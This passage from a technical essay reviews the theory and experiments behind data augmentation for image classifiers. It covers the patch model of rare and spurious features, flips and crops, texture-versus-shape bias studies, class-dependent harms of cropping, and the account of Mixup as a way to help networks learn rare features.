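compared with nearly 1 for a very common feature. In the example, σ² is about 10 and there are 10 left-facing photographs, so the left-facing view has a coefficient of about one half. The classifier has partly memorised those photographs, but this does little harm, because the noise in a new photograph barely overlaps with the memorised noise. With two features and d = 10⁸, the formula that Shen and colleagues derive puts the threshold at a share of about three in a million. The linear model would learn the left-facing view without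 any flips.

Shen and colleagues also compare two simple predictors that need no gradient descent. The linear one multiplies each training patch by its example's label and averages the results. On a new example, the feature contributes about ρₖ to its output and the noise contributes about σ²/√(nd). Each of the n training noise vectors overlaps with the new one by about σ²/√d, with a random sign, so averaging makes the noise term √n times smaller than a single overlap. The non-linear predictor raises each overlap to the power q. The feature still contributes ρₖ, since a feature of length 1 overlaps with itself by 1, but the noise term becomes (σ²/√d)ᵠ/√n.

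With d = 1,000,000, n = 10,000, σ² = 3,000 and q = 3, the linear predictor can use any feature that appears in well over 3% of the examples, while the cubic predictor needs a feature to appear in well over 27%. So only the linear predictor can use a feature that appears in 10% of the examples. If flipping raises that share to 50% and doubles the number of examples, the cubic predictor's threshold falls to 19%, and both predictors can use the feature.

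The comparison shows that a non-linear model can need augmentation where a linear one does not, but only when the noise is much stronger than the theorems allow. The theorems assume that σ² is far below √d, where the cubic predictor has a lower threshold than the linear one. The neural network's trouble with rare features must therefore come from the timing of its training. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed both predictors for this distribution and that both have better thresholds than the network.

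Even with augmentation, a linear model cannot classify some data correctly. The full patch model includes feature noise, which consists of faint traces of good features that point to the wrong class. Suppose 200 background patches each contain a trace of strength 0.01. In a linear model, the traces add up to 2 and outweigh the true feature, which counts for 1. If each trace is cubed first, they add up to only 0.0002. Shen and colleagues prove that every linear classifier makes some errors because of this noise, while a suitable non-linear network makes none. The guaranteed difference is small, though. If there are 202 patches, the rarest feature appears in 1% of examples, and the traces outweigh the true feature half of the time, the lower bound on the linear error rate is about 0.0025%.

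### What a flipped photograph is worth

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shen and colleagues, one fixed altered copy of an image helped nearly as much as a new photograph. Every augmented training set had 50,000 images, of which a share p were distinct photographs and the rest were altered copies of them. At p = 0.6, 20,000 of the 30,000 photographs had one copy each. At p = 0.2, each of the 10,000 photographs had four copies. According to their slides for a later talk, the alteration was a random mirror flip and a random crop of up to four pixels.

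The baseline was the same network, a ResNet20, trained only on the distinct photographs. Adding the altered copies raised accuracy significantly over this baseline. Extra training steps don't explain the gain, because in the slides plain duplicates fill the baseline set up to its full size. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to important features, such as a cat's ear, appearing in slightly different places.

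The experiment is good evidence that a single copy helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by making rare features common. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and Shen and colleagues did not measure accuracy on unusual views. If left- and right-facing animals are about equally common in CIFAR-10, there is no imbalance for flips to correct.

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured the value of augmentation over a wide range of training set sizes. They used CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of the form ax^(−c) + b to the accuracy of networks trained on x images. They then used the curves to calculate how many extra real images would raise accuracy as much as a given augmentation. Mirror flips were worth relatively few extra images on small sets but continued to help up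 to about 350,000 images, an estimate extrapolated beyond the roughly 200,000 images in the dataset. They attribute this to how closely flipped images match the original distribution.

TrivialAug, which applies one of 14 changes of colour or geometry at random along with flips and crops, helped as much as about 100,000 extra images on a training set of 50,000. As the set grew, its benefit declined faster than the benefit of flips. The patch model also predicts that augmentation matters less on larger sets, because even a rare view eventually appears in more than σᵠ examples, but the extra-data explanation predicts the same decline.

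A comparison with invariant networks distinguishes better between the explanations. Geiping and colleagues built networks that give exactly the same output for an image and its mirror image. One averages its predictions for the two versions, another converts every image to a standard orientation first, and a third has the symmetry built into its filters. On small and medium training sets, an ordinary network trained with random flips was more accurate than all three. The invariant networks caught up as the training sets grew.

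The result is evidence against the invariance account, but the patch model does not fully explain it either. When a network averages its predictions over each image and its flip, every right-facing cow also pushes the filters towards the left-facing view, and the push towards each noise vector is half as strong. Training on flipped copies has the same two effects, so the patch model predicts that the averaging network and the one trained on flips will learn the rare view equally early.

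Geiping and colleagues attribute the extra benefit to randomness. Without augmentation, the gradients varied more between batches early in training, but this variation soon disappeared as the network overfitted. Random augmentation made it last longer. The networks with more variation late in training also ended in flatter regions, where the weights could move further in a random direction before the loss reached 1. Fixing four copies of each image in advance reduced the late variation. This evidence is a correlation. It suggests that random flips do more than make rare views common, but it does not exclude the account by Shen and colleagues, in which gradients also fade once a network has memorised its training examples.

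### More examples of the common view

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance more directly on artificial data. Each input was a row of 15 pixels with three channels. One pixel held the good feature, (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1) depending on the label, and the others held Gaussian noise. The position of the good pixel represented the view. One training set contained each position about equally often. A second added many more examples to these, all with the good pixel in position 3. Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ordinary ReLU activations on each set to at least 99% training accuracy, then tested it on balanced data.

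Unless the noise was very strong, the larger set led to no better test accuracy than the balanced one, even though every additional example was correct. With very strong noise, the balanced set was too small for the network to learn any position, and the larger set helped because the network could at least learn position 3.

The growth equations explain why the additional examples did not help, but not why they sometimes reduced accuracy. Suppose a training set has 40 left-facing and 40 right-facing animals, and we add 920 right-facing ones. The left-facing share falls from 50% to 4%, so learning that view takes 12.5 times as long. But there are also 12.5 times as many examples, so memorising each one takes 12.5 times as long. Whether the network learns the left-facing view before it memorises the examples therefore depends only on the number of left-facing animals. That number is still 40,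 so something else must have caused the loss of accuracy.

The patch model also assumes that learning one view does nothing for another, because the features are at right angles. Shen and colleagues take their experiment as a warning not to expect much help between views even in convolutional networks, where applying the same filters at every position might seem to provide it. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found something similar with changes such as lighting and background, which affect all classes in much the same way. Networks were much less invariant to these changes on classes with few training examples than on large ones, even when training compensated for the imbalance. Seeing thousands of dogs in different lighting does not teach a network to ignore lighting on a rare animal. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem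 by training a generative model to reproduce such changes and applying it to the small classes, which is a form of augmentation.

### Which transformations qualify

Flips make a rare feature common only if they turn a common feature into it. If 1% of the photographs show cows from directly above, flipping the other 99% produces no more views from above. The mirror images still double the number of noise vectors, but in the example with 1,000 photographs this only raises the memorisation time from 33 to 67, short of the 100 needed to learn the view. Such features require another method, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images. The transformation must also preserve the label, which flipping a lower-case "b" doesn't do, because the result looks much like a "d".

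A flip that turns useful features into useless ones should not help. It halves the share of each useful feature and doubles the number of examples, so both times double and their order stays the same. Geiping and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They chose one CIFAR-10 image from each of the ten classes and trained a network to recognize these images at different rotations. No rotation turns a picture into its mirror image, so flipped copies never appear in the test set. Flips still improved test accuracy, though random crops improved it much more.

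The likely reason is that a mirror image keeps the colours and many of the small patterns of the original. These features remain just as common after flipping, while the noise becomes harder to memorise. The patch model could include features that the transformation leaves unchanged, but the theorems by Shen and colleagues assume that it changes every feature.

### Training time, width and dimension

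Training for longer than Theorem 3 covers might let the network learn the rare features, but the logistic loss makes this slow. A memorised example's weight in the gradient falls roughly in inverse proportion to the training time, so the total push it adds grows only with the logarithm of that time. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the left-facing view has received a third of the push it needs when memorisation occurs. If σ₀ is small, the rest could take impractically long. Shen and colleagues limit the training time mainly because the network's weights may otherwise grow without bound, and they suggest that weight decay, which steadily shrinks those weights, could remove the limit.

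The proof limits the network's width because it tracks only the filter that responds most strongly to each feature or noise vector. When the number of filters is proportional to log d, that filter dominates the output. A proof for much wider networks would have to track all the filters and rescale the output. The network also has only two layers, and training adjusts only the first.

The required dimension is far larger than that of real images. For 50,000 images and their mirror images, each patch would need many more than 10¹⁰ coordinates, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Shen and colleagues believe that a dimension much larger than n would be enough, but CIFAR-10 does not meet that condition either. Even their example parameters satisfy the assumption on dimension only in the limit, because the two sides of the inequality differ by a factor of d^0.01, which reaches 10 only when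 d = 10¹⁰⁰.

The activation function also matters, because a feature takes off suddenly only if its growth rate rises with its response. Two related analyses suggest that features and noise compete under more general conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) derives conditions under which a network mainly learns the good feature or mainly memorises noise. Which case occurs depends on the number of examples, the strength of the feature, the noise level and the dimension, and the error on new data changes abruptly between the two. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similarly sharp transition for the standard ReLU activation, even when some training labels are wrong.

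However, the ReLU proof relies on a ratio of coefficients that stays constant during training, which suggests that the feature and the noise grow together, much as they do in a linear model. Neither analysis covers augmentation or multiple features that differ in frequency. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine whether a ReLU network neglects rare features as completely as Theorem 3 implies. The 15-pixel experiment is the most direct evidence from Shen and colleagues that views compete in such networks.

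### Which shifts in the data the result covers

Shen and colleagues point out that a network that has learned all K features stays accurate when the proportions of those features change, for example on the farm where every animal faces left. The theorems imply no other gain in out-of-distribution generalisation. Even the augmented network would do no better than chance on a test set with a view outside the original K.

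The theorems by Shen and colleagues cover only changes in how often each feature occurs, but augmentation can also help when the images themselves look different. Geiping and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The stronger augmentations helped more on this test than any number of additional ordinary images. Geiping and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of images that these augmentations produce, which covers much of the test data.

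A mirror flip also leaves the grass behind a cow as predictive of the label as before. In their experiments on spurious features, Shen and colleagues use shifts and crops instead of flips.

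## Shifts, crops and restyled images: making spurious features harder to learn

Augmentation can also help a network learn a good feature by slowing its learning of a spurious one. If augmentation makes grass harder to use for classifying cows, photographs of cows on grass keep contributing strongly to the gradient for longer, which gives the network more time to learn features of the cow itself. Shen and colleagues' calculation for spurious features is only an informal argument, separate from their two theorems.

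### How fast a network learns the grass

Add to the patch model a direction u of length 1, at right angles to all the good features. It appears in a share a of the examples with label +1 and in a smaller share b of those with label −1. A good feature has opposite signs in the two classes, but u looks the same in both. Cow photographs with grass push the filters towards u and other photographs with grass push them away, so only the difference between the shares matters. Let r be the largest response of any filter to u. If both classes are equally common, averaging over the training set gives

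dr/dt = ¼ (a − b) r^(q−1).

The network therefore learns u after a time of about 2/(σ₀^(q−2)(a − b)), on the scale where a good feature takes 1/(σ₀^(q−2)ρₖ).

Shen and colleagues print this time with an extra factor of n, which appears to be a slip. The number of photographs with grass grows in proportion to n, and averaging divides by n, so the two cancel. They leave out the n when they estimate the size of the same term a few lines later, and in the growth law in their lecture slides. The extra factor would also defeat their argument, because the network would always memorise its examples before it learned any spurious feature. Memorising an example takes n/(σ₀^(q−2)σᵠ), where σᵠ is well above 1, while a − b is at most 1.

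Suppose grass appears in 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the others. In the units of the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, the network learns the grass after 2.5 units, memorises a photograph after 33 and would need 100 to learn the left-facing view. It soon uses the grass to classify the photographs of left-facing cows on grass, and from then on those photographs barely affect the weights.

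Blurring the images makes the grass fainter. The learning time is inversely proportional to the q-th power of a feature's magnitude, so with q = 3, reducing the grass to a third of its strength raises the time from 2.5 to 68 units. The network would then memorise those photographs before it learned the grass. But it would still not learn the left-facing view, which takes 100 units. Weakening a spurious feature is enough only if the network can learn the good feature faster than it memorises noise. (Blurring probably weakens some of the noise too, which would delay memorisation.)

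Shen and colleagues point out that a network can fit a spurious feature that is weaker than the noise in each image, if enough images share it.

### Moving one row of pixels

Shen and colleagues tested this idea on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels. They generated one row of 32 random values and added it to the first colour channel of a fraction p of the images, at one fixed height in the upper half of cat images and another in the lower half of dog images. The row's values were the same for both classes, so only its height indicated the class.

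They compared three ways of preparing the training images:

- a fixed crop of the central 28 by 28 pixels, which served as the baseline
- a new random crop of 28 by 28 pixels in each epoch (one pass through the training set)
- a random shift of the added row alone, by up to two pixels up or down in each epoch, followed by the central crop

With either augmentation, the added row can appear at any of five heights. If the original image's rows are numbered from 0, a row added at height 9 ends up anywhere from 5 to 9 in the cropped image. The test images had no added row, so a network could classify them only by the animal. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet20 for 120 epochs, repeated each run five times and plotted test accuracy against p.

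| Height in cat and dog images | Heights after augmentation | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 22 | 5–9 and 18–22, fully separate | Both augmentations improve it |
| 12 and 19 | 8–12 and 15–19, fully separate | Both augmentations improve it |
| 15 and 16 | 11–15 and 12–16, mostly shared | With augmentation, it stays about the same for almost every p |

The last result is unsurprising, because after augmentation the two classes share four of their five heights, so the row gives little information about the label. The other two pairs are more informative. In those, the row still identifies the class perfectly wherever it appears, so augmentation has made it harder to learn without making it less reliable.

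Moving only the row is the best control in this experiment. A random crop also shifts the animals, which might teach the network something useful about cats and dogs. Moving the row leaves every other pixel as it was in the baseline, so any gain must come from the change to the spurious feature. Random crops sometimes raised accuracy further, which Shen and colleagues attribute to crops also shifting the good features.

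The experiment does not match the calculation exactly. The row is equally common in both classes, so a − b is zero, and the network in the patch model ignores patch order, so it could not use the row's height. A ResNet20 evidently can, since in the slides its accuracy on clean cat and dog images approaches 50%, no better than guessing, when every training image contains the spurious row. If we treat the row at each height as a separate feature, spreading it over five heights makes each feature a fifth as common and multiplies the learning time by five. In practice the factor is probably smaller, since a convolutional network applies the same filters at every height.

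The test is also mild because the test images lack the row. A harder test would add the cats' row to images of dogs, as measuring worst-group accuracy requires. Moving only the row also depends on knowing that it is spurious. Random crops don't need this knowledge, but they can also remove good features.

### Texture and shape in photographs

Texture is the nearest equivalent to the added row in natural photographs. Whether it is spurious depends on the distribution shift. Wrinkled grey skin indicates an elephant in most photographs, but a line drawing of an elephant lacks this texture.

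Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely on shape or texture. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave this picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly go by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet. Repainting at random makes every texture about equally common in every class, so a − b in the calculation above is close to zero.

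Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks can learn shape as easily as texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture), so that the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from the training images, including the way engineers crop them.

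The standard random crop keeps between 8% and 100% of an image's area. It often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. To measure the effect, Hermann and colleagues took the repainted pictures that a network classified by either shape or texture and calculated the percentage it classified by shape. Replacing random crops with central ones raised this shape score for all four networks they tried, from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 70.7%.

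Changing the images' appearance had the opposite effect to random crops. Applied to half of the training images, Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's score from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating the images by multiples of 90 degrees made no difference. In a linear model, uniform noise suppresses whichever feature is faint. Here the faint feature is often texture, which consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise does more damage to texture, the cue that fails on drawings.

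Hermann and colleagues then combined the changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it. The last two columns show accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes and on repainted test images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | ImageNet | Sketches | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
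| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + changes applied to 75% of images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + training for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The combination improved OOD generalisation, but the shape score poorly predicts by how much. Colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches. The last two steps raised the shape score by 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, and accuracy on ordinary photographs kept falling.

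Because the score is a ratio, it can also rise when a network merely gets worse at recognising texture, the spurious feature. Sobel filtering, which reduces an image to its edges, raised the score from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because the share of pictures classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. The share classified by shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of networks trained on ImageNet contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. Some of these networks had apparently learned a good deal about shape but gave it little weight in the final decision. This complicates the account by Shen and colleagues, in which a network fails to learn the good feature.

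### Newer measurements of shape and texture

Work from 2025 and 2026 raises further doubts about using the repainted pictures as a test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirms that a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70–80% of the conflicting pictures. However, style transfer also covers the background with the conflicting texture. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did on the usual test, so the scores can depend on how the test pictures are made as well as on what the network has learned.

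*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows pictures in which outlines from the texture image survive the repainting, so a network that names the "texture" class may be responding to a shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion altogether, based on experiments that suppress features in a controlled way instead of setting shape against texture.

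*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) instead tests one cue at a time, comparing accuracy on images stripped of texture with accuracy on images stripped of shape. Four of its networks were trained on ImageNet images that were either stylised or cut into patches and shuffled. They developed extreme preferences for shape or texture, by both this measure and the older one. So augmentation does change which cue a network uses, even if the older score misjudges by how much. The networks trained on shuffled patches were more accurate on ordinary photographs than those trained on stylised images, which suggests that texture is the more useful cue when the data does not shift.

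The same approach works for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), training a convolutional network on fully stylised street scenes raised its shape measure by more than 30 percentage points. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) studies near-infrared images from cars. Networks trained only on synthetic images relied mostly on texture, and stylising those images made the networks rely more on shape. Full stylisation affected SegFormer and Mask2Former strongly but DeepLabV3+ more mildly, and DeepLabV3+ still responded strongly to texture.

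### Crops that remove the good feature

Random crops weaken the spurious row in the cat and dog experiment, but on ImageNet they weaken shape. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly aggressive crops, 20 times per setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

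Some of the damage carried over to other data. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted only a new linear classifier on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. Aggressive crops during ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one of the new classes from 70% to 30%. The new classifier could reweight the frozen features freely, so the features themselves must have become less useful for that class.

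Their explanation is that the same crop preserves the label for some classes and not for others. When they showed cropped images to six pretrained networks, 8% of the image was enough for a correct answer in some classes, while in others accuracy started to fall when about half of the image was gone. Cropping every class equally therefore leaves some classes with far fewer usable examples. In the patch model, this corresponds to lowering ρₖ for those classes' good features. Lost labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because weight decay also helped some classes and harmed others without altering any image.

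Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each test image has one official label, although several may be correct. When they rescored the networks with labels that accept more than one correct answer, the average drop for the 50 classes with the largest losses shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the official labels, but under the new ones it was highest with the strongest crops.

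Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the real losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and the network learns to classify the wheel as a car. It then predicts "car" for photographs from the class "wheel". A crop can also remove the good feature and keep a spurious one. For example, cropping a photograph labelled "academic gown" may leave only the mortarboard, the flat cap that graduates wear with the gown, so the network learns to predict "academic gown" from the cap alone.

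The confusions in the most affected classes fell into four types. About 53% were between similar objects such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% between objects that often appear together, and 16% between classes that are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects such as a bath towel and a pillow, which share simple visual features.

### Which classes to crop less

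When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes still fell just as fast. They suggest that augmenting the other classes is enough to bias the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues give a more specific explanation, which is that some cropped cars still look like wheels even if the images of wheels are left uncropped. In their own comparison, exempting the harmed classes from cropping reduced average accuracy on the 50 most affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%.

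They instead cropped less aggressively in the classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimised the total of missed and false detections. Changing 50 of the 1,000 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points, to 76.7%. Using milder crops for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes to 59.1% but reduced the overall average to 74.7%.

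*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a two-player game and reports smaller gaps in accuracy between classes on five datasets. Both methods judge an augmentation by its effect on each class. This would reveal a crop that makes the network mistake wheels for cars, but not necessarily one that leaves it relying on grass to recognize cows, because most cows in an ordinary test set also stand on grass.

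## Mixup: common features help rare ones along

Flips, crops and restyling each alter one photograph at a time. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced a method that blends two. Mixup picks two training examples at random and averages both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

If xᵢ shows a cow, xⱼ shows a horse and λ is 0.7, the new image is 70% cow photograph and 30% horse photograph, and its label gives 0.7 to "cow" and 0.3 to "horse". Mixup draws λ from the Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A small α usually leaves one photograph almost intact, and a very large α makes nearly every mixture about half and half.

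Mixup reduced a ResNet-18's error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced a ResNet-50's error by only 0.2 percentage points after 90 epochs of training, but by 1.5 points after 200.

Zhang and colleagues justify mixup by how it makes a network behave between training examples. A network that fits the mixtures has to change its prediction steadily from one label to the other as one photograph is blended into the other. They argue that this reduces erratic predictions away from the training data, and that linear behavior is among the simplest a network could learn there. The 2026 essay *Position* still gives this as the standard explanation, but classifies it as a heuristic.

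### Labels that do not match the mixture

If linear behaviour explains the gain, the labels should have to match the mixture. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the first image a share λ of the input and a different share g of the label. They trained a ResNet18 and a VGG16 without flips, crops or weight decay, under five rules:

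- no mixing
- ordinary Mixup, with λ = g drawn between 0.5 and 1
- λ drawn between 0.5 and 1, with g = 1.5 − λ
- λ and g drawn independently between 0.5 and 1
- λ fixed at 0.7 and g at 0.8

All four kinds of mixing beat standard training by a wide margin, and some of the mismatched rules did at least as well as ordinary Mixup. Under the third rule, an image that is 90% cow gets a label that is only 60% cow. Under the fourth, the ideal network predicts 0.75 for the dominant image whatever its share, so its prediction jumps at the midpoint.

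This is good evidence that the gain does not require exact linearity. The gain could still come from a looser kind of smoothing, since all these rules penalise a network that is certain about a blend. The labels also matter to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the images but kept only the dominant image's label, the error on CIFAR-10 was 5.2%, compared with 5.5% without mixing and 4.2% with full Mixup.

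### Features that no flip connects

Zou and colleagues instead look for the explanation in the order in which networks learn features. Shen and colleagues had shown that augmentation helps when it turns common features into rare ones, but flipping an image can't turn a brown cow into a black one or a front view into a side view.

The mixup analysis uses a version of the patch model with two classes, say cows and horses. Most cow photographs contain a common feature v, and a small share ρ contain a rare feature v′ instead. Horse photographs likewise contain either a common feature u or a rare feature u′. All four feature directions are at right angles to one another, so v does not resemble v′. Some background patches hold a faint trace of v or u, chosen at random regardless of the label, and the rest hold random noise. The network has one output per class and squares each filter's response,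 which corresponds to q = 2 in the earlier growth equations. Each response therefore grows exponentially, and only the rates differ.

Zou and colleagues set ρ to about n^(−3/4), the squared length of the noise, σ², to about √n, and the strength of the traces to 1/n. If n = 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, 10 photographs contain a rare feature. The response to a common feature then grows at a rate of 1, the response to one example's noise at σ²/n = 0.01, and the response to a rare feature at ρ = 0.001.

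Suppose the initial responses to the features are about 10⁻¹³, consistent with the tiny initial weights that the proof requires. Under standard training, the network learns the common features after about 30 units of time and memorises the noise in the 10 remaining photographs after about 2,800. By then, its response to the rare features has grown 16-fold, to around 10⁻¹², and the gradient is too small to increase it much further.

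The faint traces of v and u in the background therefore decide the prediction for a new black cow, and the prediction is wrong about half of the time. By Theorem 4.1, standard training has an error of at least ρ/2.01. For n = 10,000 that is only 0.05%, because so few examples contain the rare features. On a test set of only black cows and the equivalent rare horses, the error would be close to 50%.

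### One mixed patch, one gradient step

Now blend a brown cow with a black one, and suppose that their features fall in the same patch. With λ = 0.7, that patch is

z = 0.7v + 0.3v′.

Suppose a filter that counts towards "cow" has begun to respond to the common feature, with w · v = 0.1, but hardly responds to the rare one, with w · v′ = 0.001. Its response to the mixed patch is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0703.

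The label is entirely "cow", so the example has the usual starting weight of one half. The slope of the squared response is twice the response, and this factor of two cancels the one half. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.1 × 0.0703 × z to the filter. The rare feature makes up 0.3 of z, so the response to it rises by 0.0021, from 0.001 to 0.0031.

If the network had seen the black cow unmixed, the filter's response to the patch would have been 0.001 and the step would have added 0.0001. Mixing makes the step towards the rare feature 21 times larger, almost entirely because the filter already responds to the common feature.

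This effect requires the squared activation. In a linear model, the push towards v′ does not depend on how strongly the filter already responds to v, so the common feature cannot help the filter learn v′. Consistent with this, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that Mixup and standard training lead to the same classifier for a large class of linear models on high-dimensional, separable data.

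### From one step to the whole training set

Zou and colleagues sum these pushes over all n² pairs of examples. Lemma 5.5 gives the main coefficients for early training, while every network output is still below a small number ζ. Each coefficient measures how strongly the current response to one vector drives the response to another.

| Response that drives the growth | Response that grows | Coefficient |
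|---|---|---|
| Common cow feature | Common cow feature | constant |
| Noise in one example | The same noise | σ²/n |
| Common cow feature | Rare cow feature, in "cow" filters | ρ/P |
| Common horse feature | Rare cow feature, in "horse" filters | at most about ζρ/P |

P is the number of patches. It appears because two features chosen at random land in the same patch once in P times.

The third coefficient is smaller than the one for noise, but it multiplies the fastest-growing response in the model, which grows exponentially. The response to the rare feature therefore stays at a roughly fixed fraction, about ρ, of the response to the common feature, instead of having to grow from its own tiny starting value. In the example, the response to the black cow after 30 units would be about 0.001 instead of 10⁻¹³.

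The last coefficient is small because the effects of mixing different classes nearly cancel. For example, a black cow can be blended with a common horse. If the cow makes up 70% of the image, the label for "horse" is 0.3, which is 0.2 below the network's initial prediction of 0.5, so the training step pushes the "horse" filters away from the rare cow feature. If the cow makes up 30%, the label is 0.7, which is 0.2 above the prediction, so the step pushes the filters toward the feature by the same amount. The remainder depends on how far the network's outputs have moved from zero.

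Theorem 4.2 concludes that the error under Mixup is close to zero at some point in training. A response of 0.001 to the rare feature is enough for this because, on a new black cow, only the traces can outweigh it. After squaring, the rare feature contributes 10⁻⁶ of what a common feature would, and a trace of strength 1/n contributes 10⁻⁸. The margin is small in absolute terms. If photographs from a new source had background traces of strength 0.01, those traces would contribute 10⁻⁴ and the network would again guess.

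### Mixing within a class

In this calculation, the helpful mixtures combine two photographs of the same class, so mixing only within classes should couple the common and rare features at least as well as full Mixup. But Zhang and colleagues had tried this on CIFAR-10, and it helped little.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error, weight decay 0.0001 | Error, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.53% | 5.18% |
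| Mixing within each class | 5.23% | 5.55% |
| Full Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |

The coupling that Zou and colleagues prove may be real, but it cannot account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10. Either few of the dataset's features are rare in the sense the proof requires, or mixing across classes has an effect that their calculation omits.

Mixup might help by obstructing memorisation directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. By the end of standard training, the network fitted more than 99% of the corrupted labels and its test error was 44.6%. With strong Mixup (α = 32), its predictions disagreed with 86% of the corrupted labels, close to the 90% expected by chance, and its test error was 12.7%. In the patch model, slower memorisation would give the network more time to learn rare features, whether or not common features helped it learn them.

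### Switching Mixup off

According to Zou and colleagues, the network learns to respond to the rare features early, while the common features are growing. After a switch to standard training, each step on a rare example still strengthens the response to its feature, so the network does not lose it. The rates above imply that the network would also memorise the noise in those examples, but this does no harm once the feature outweighs the memorised noise.

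They tested this on 300 artificial examples, a tenth of which had rare features. Mixup learned the rare features much better than standard training. Stopping Mixup after 10,000 of 20,000 steps preserved the network's response to the rare features and increased its response to the common ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 reached substantially higher accuracy when Mixup stopped after 125 of 200 epochs than when it continued throughout. With flips, crops and weight decay added, stopping Mixup after 150 epochs worked better than using it throughout for all four networks they tried.

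*Mixup Without Hesitation* (Yu, Wang and Wu, 2021) compared the effects of applying Mixup in different halves of training, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with flips and crops.

| When Mixup was on | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 74.20% |
| First half only | 75.87% |
| Second half only | 72.50% |
| Throughout | 75.25% |

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy with Mixup throughout training and 76.8% when Yu and colleagues stopped Mixup after either 60% or 90% of training. Stopping too late can lower accuracy. When they trained with Mixup for 200 epochs and then added 25 epochs without it at the final, low learning rate, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.7% to 60.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

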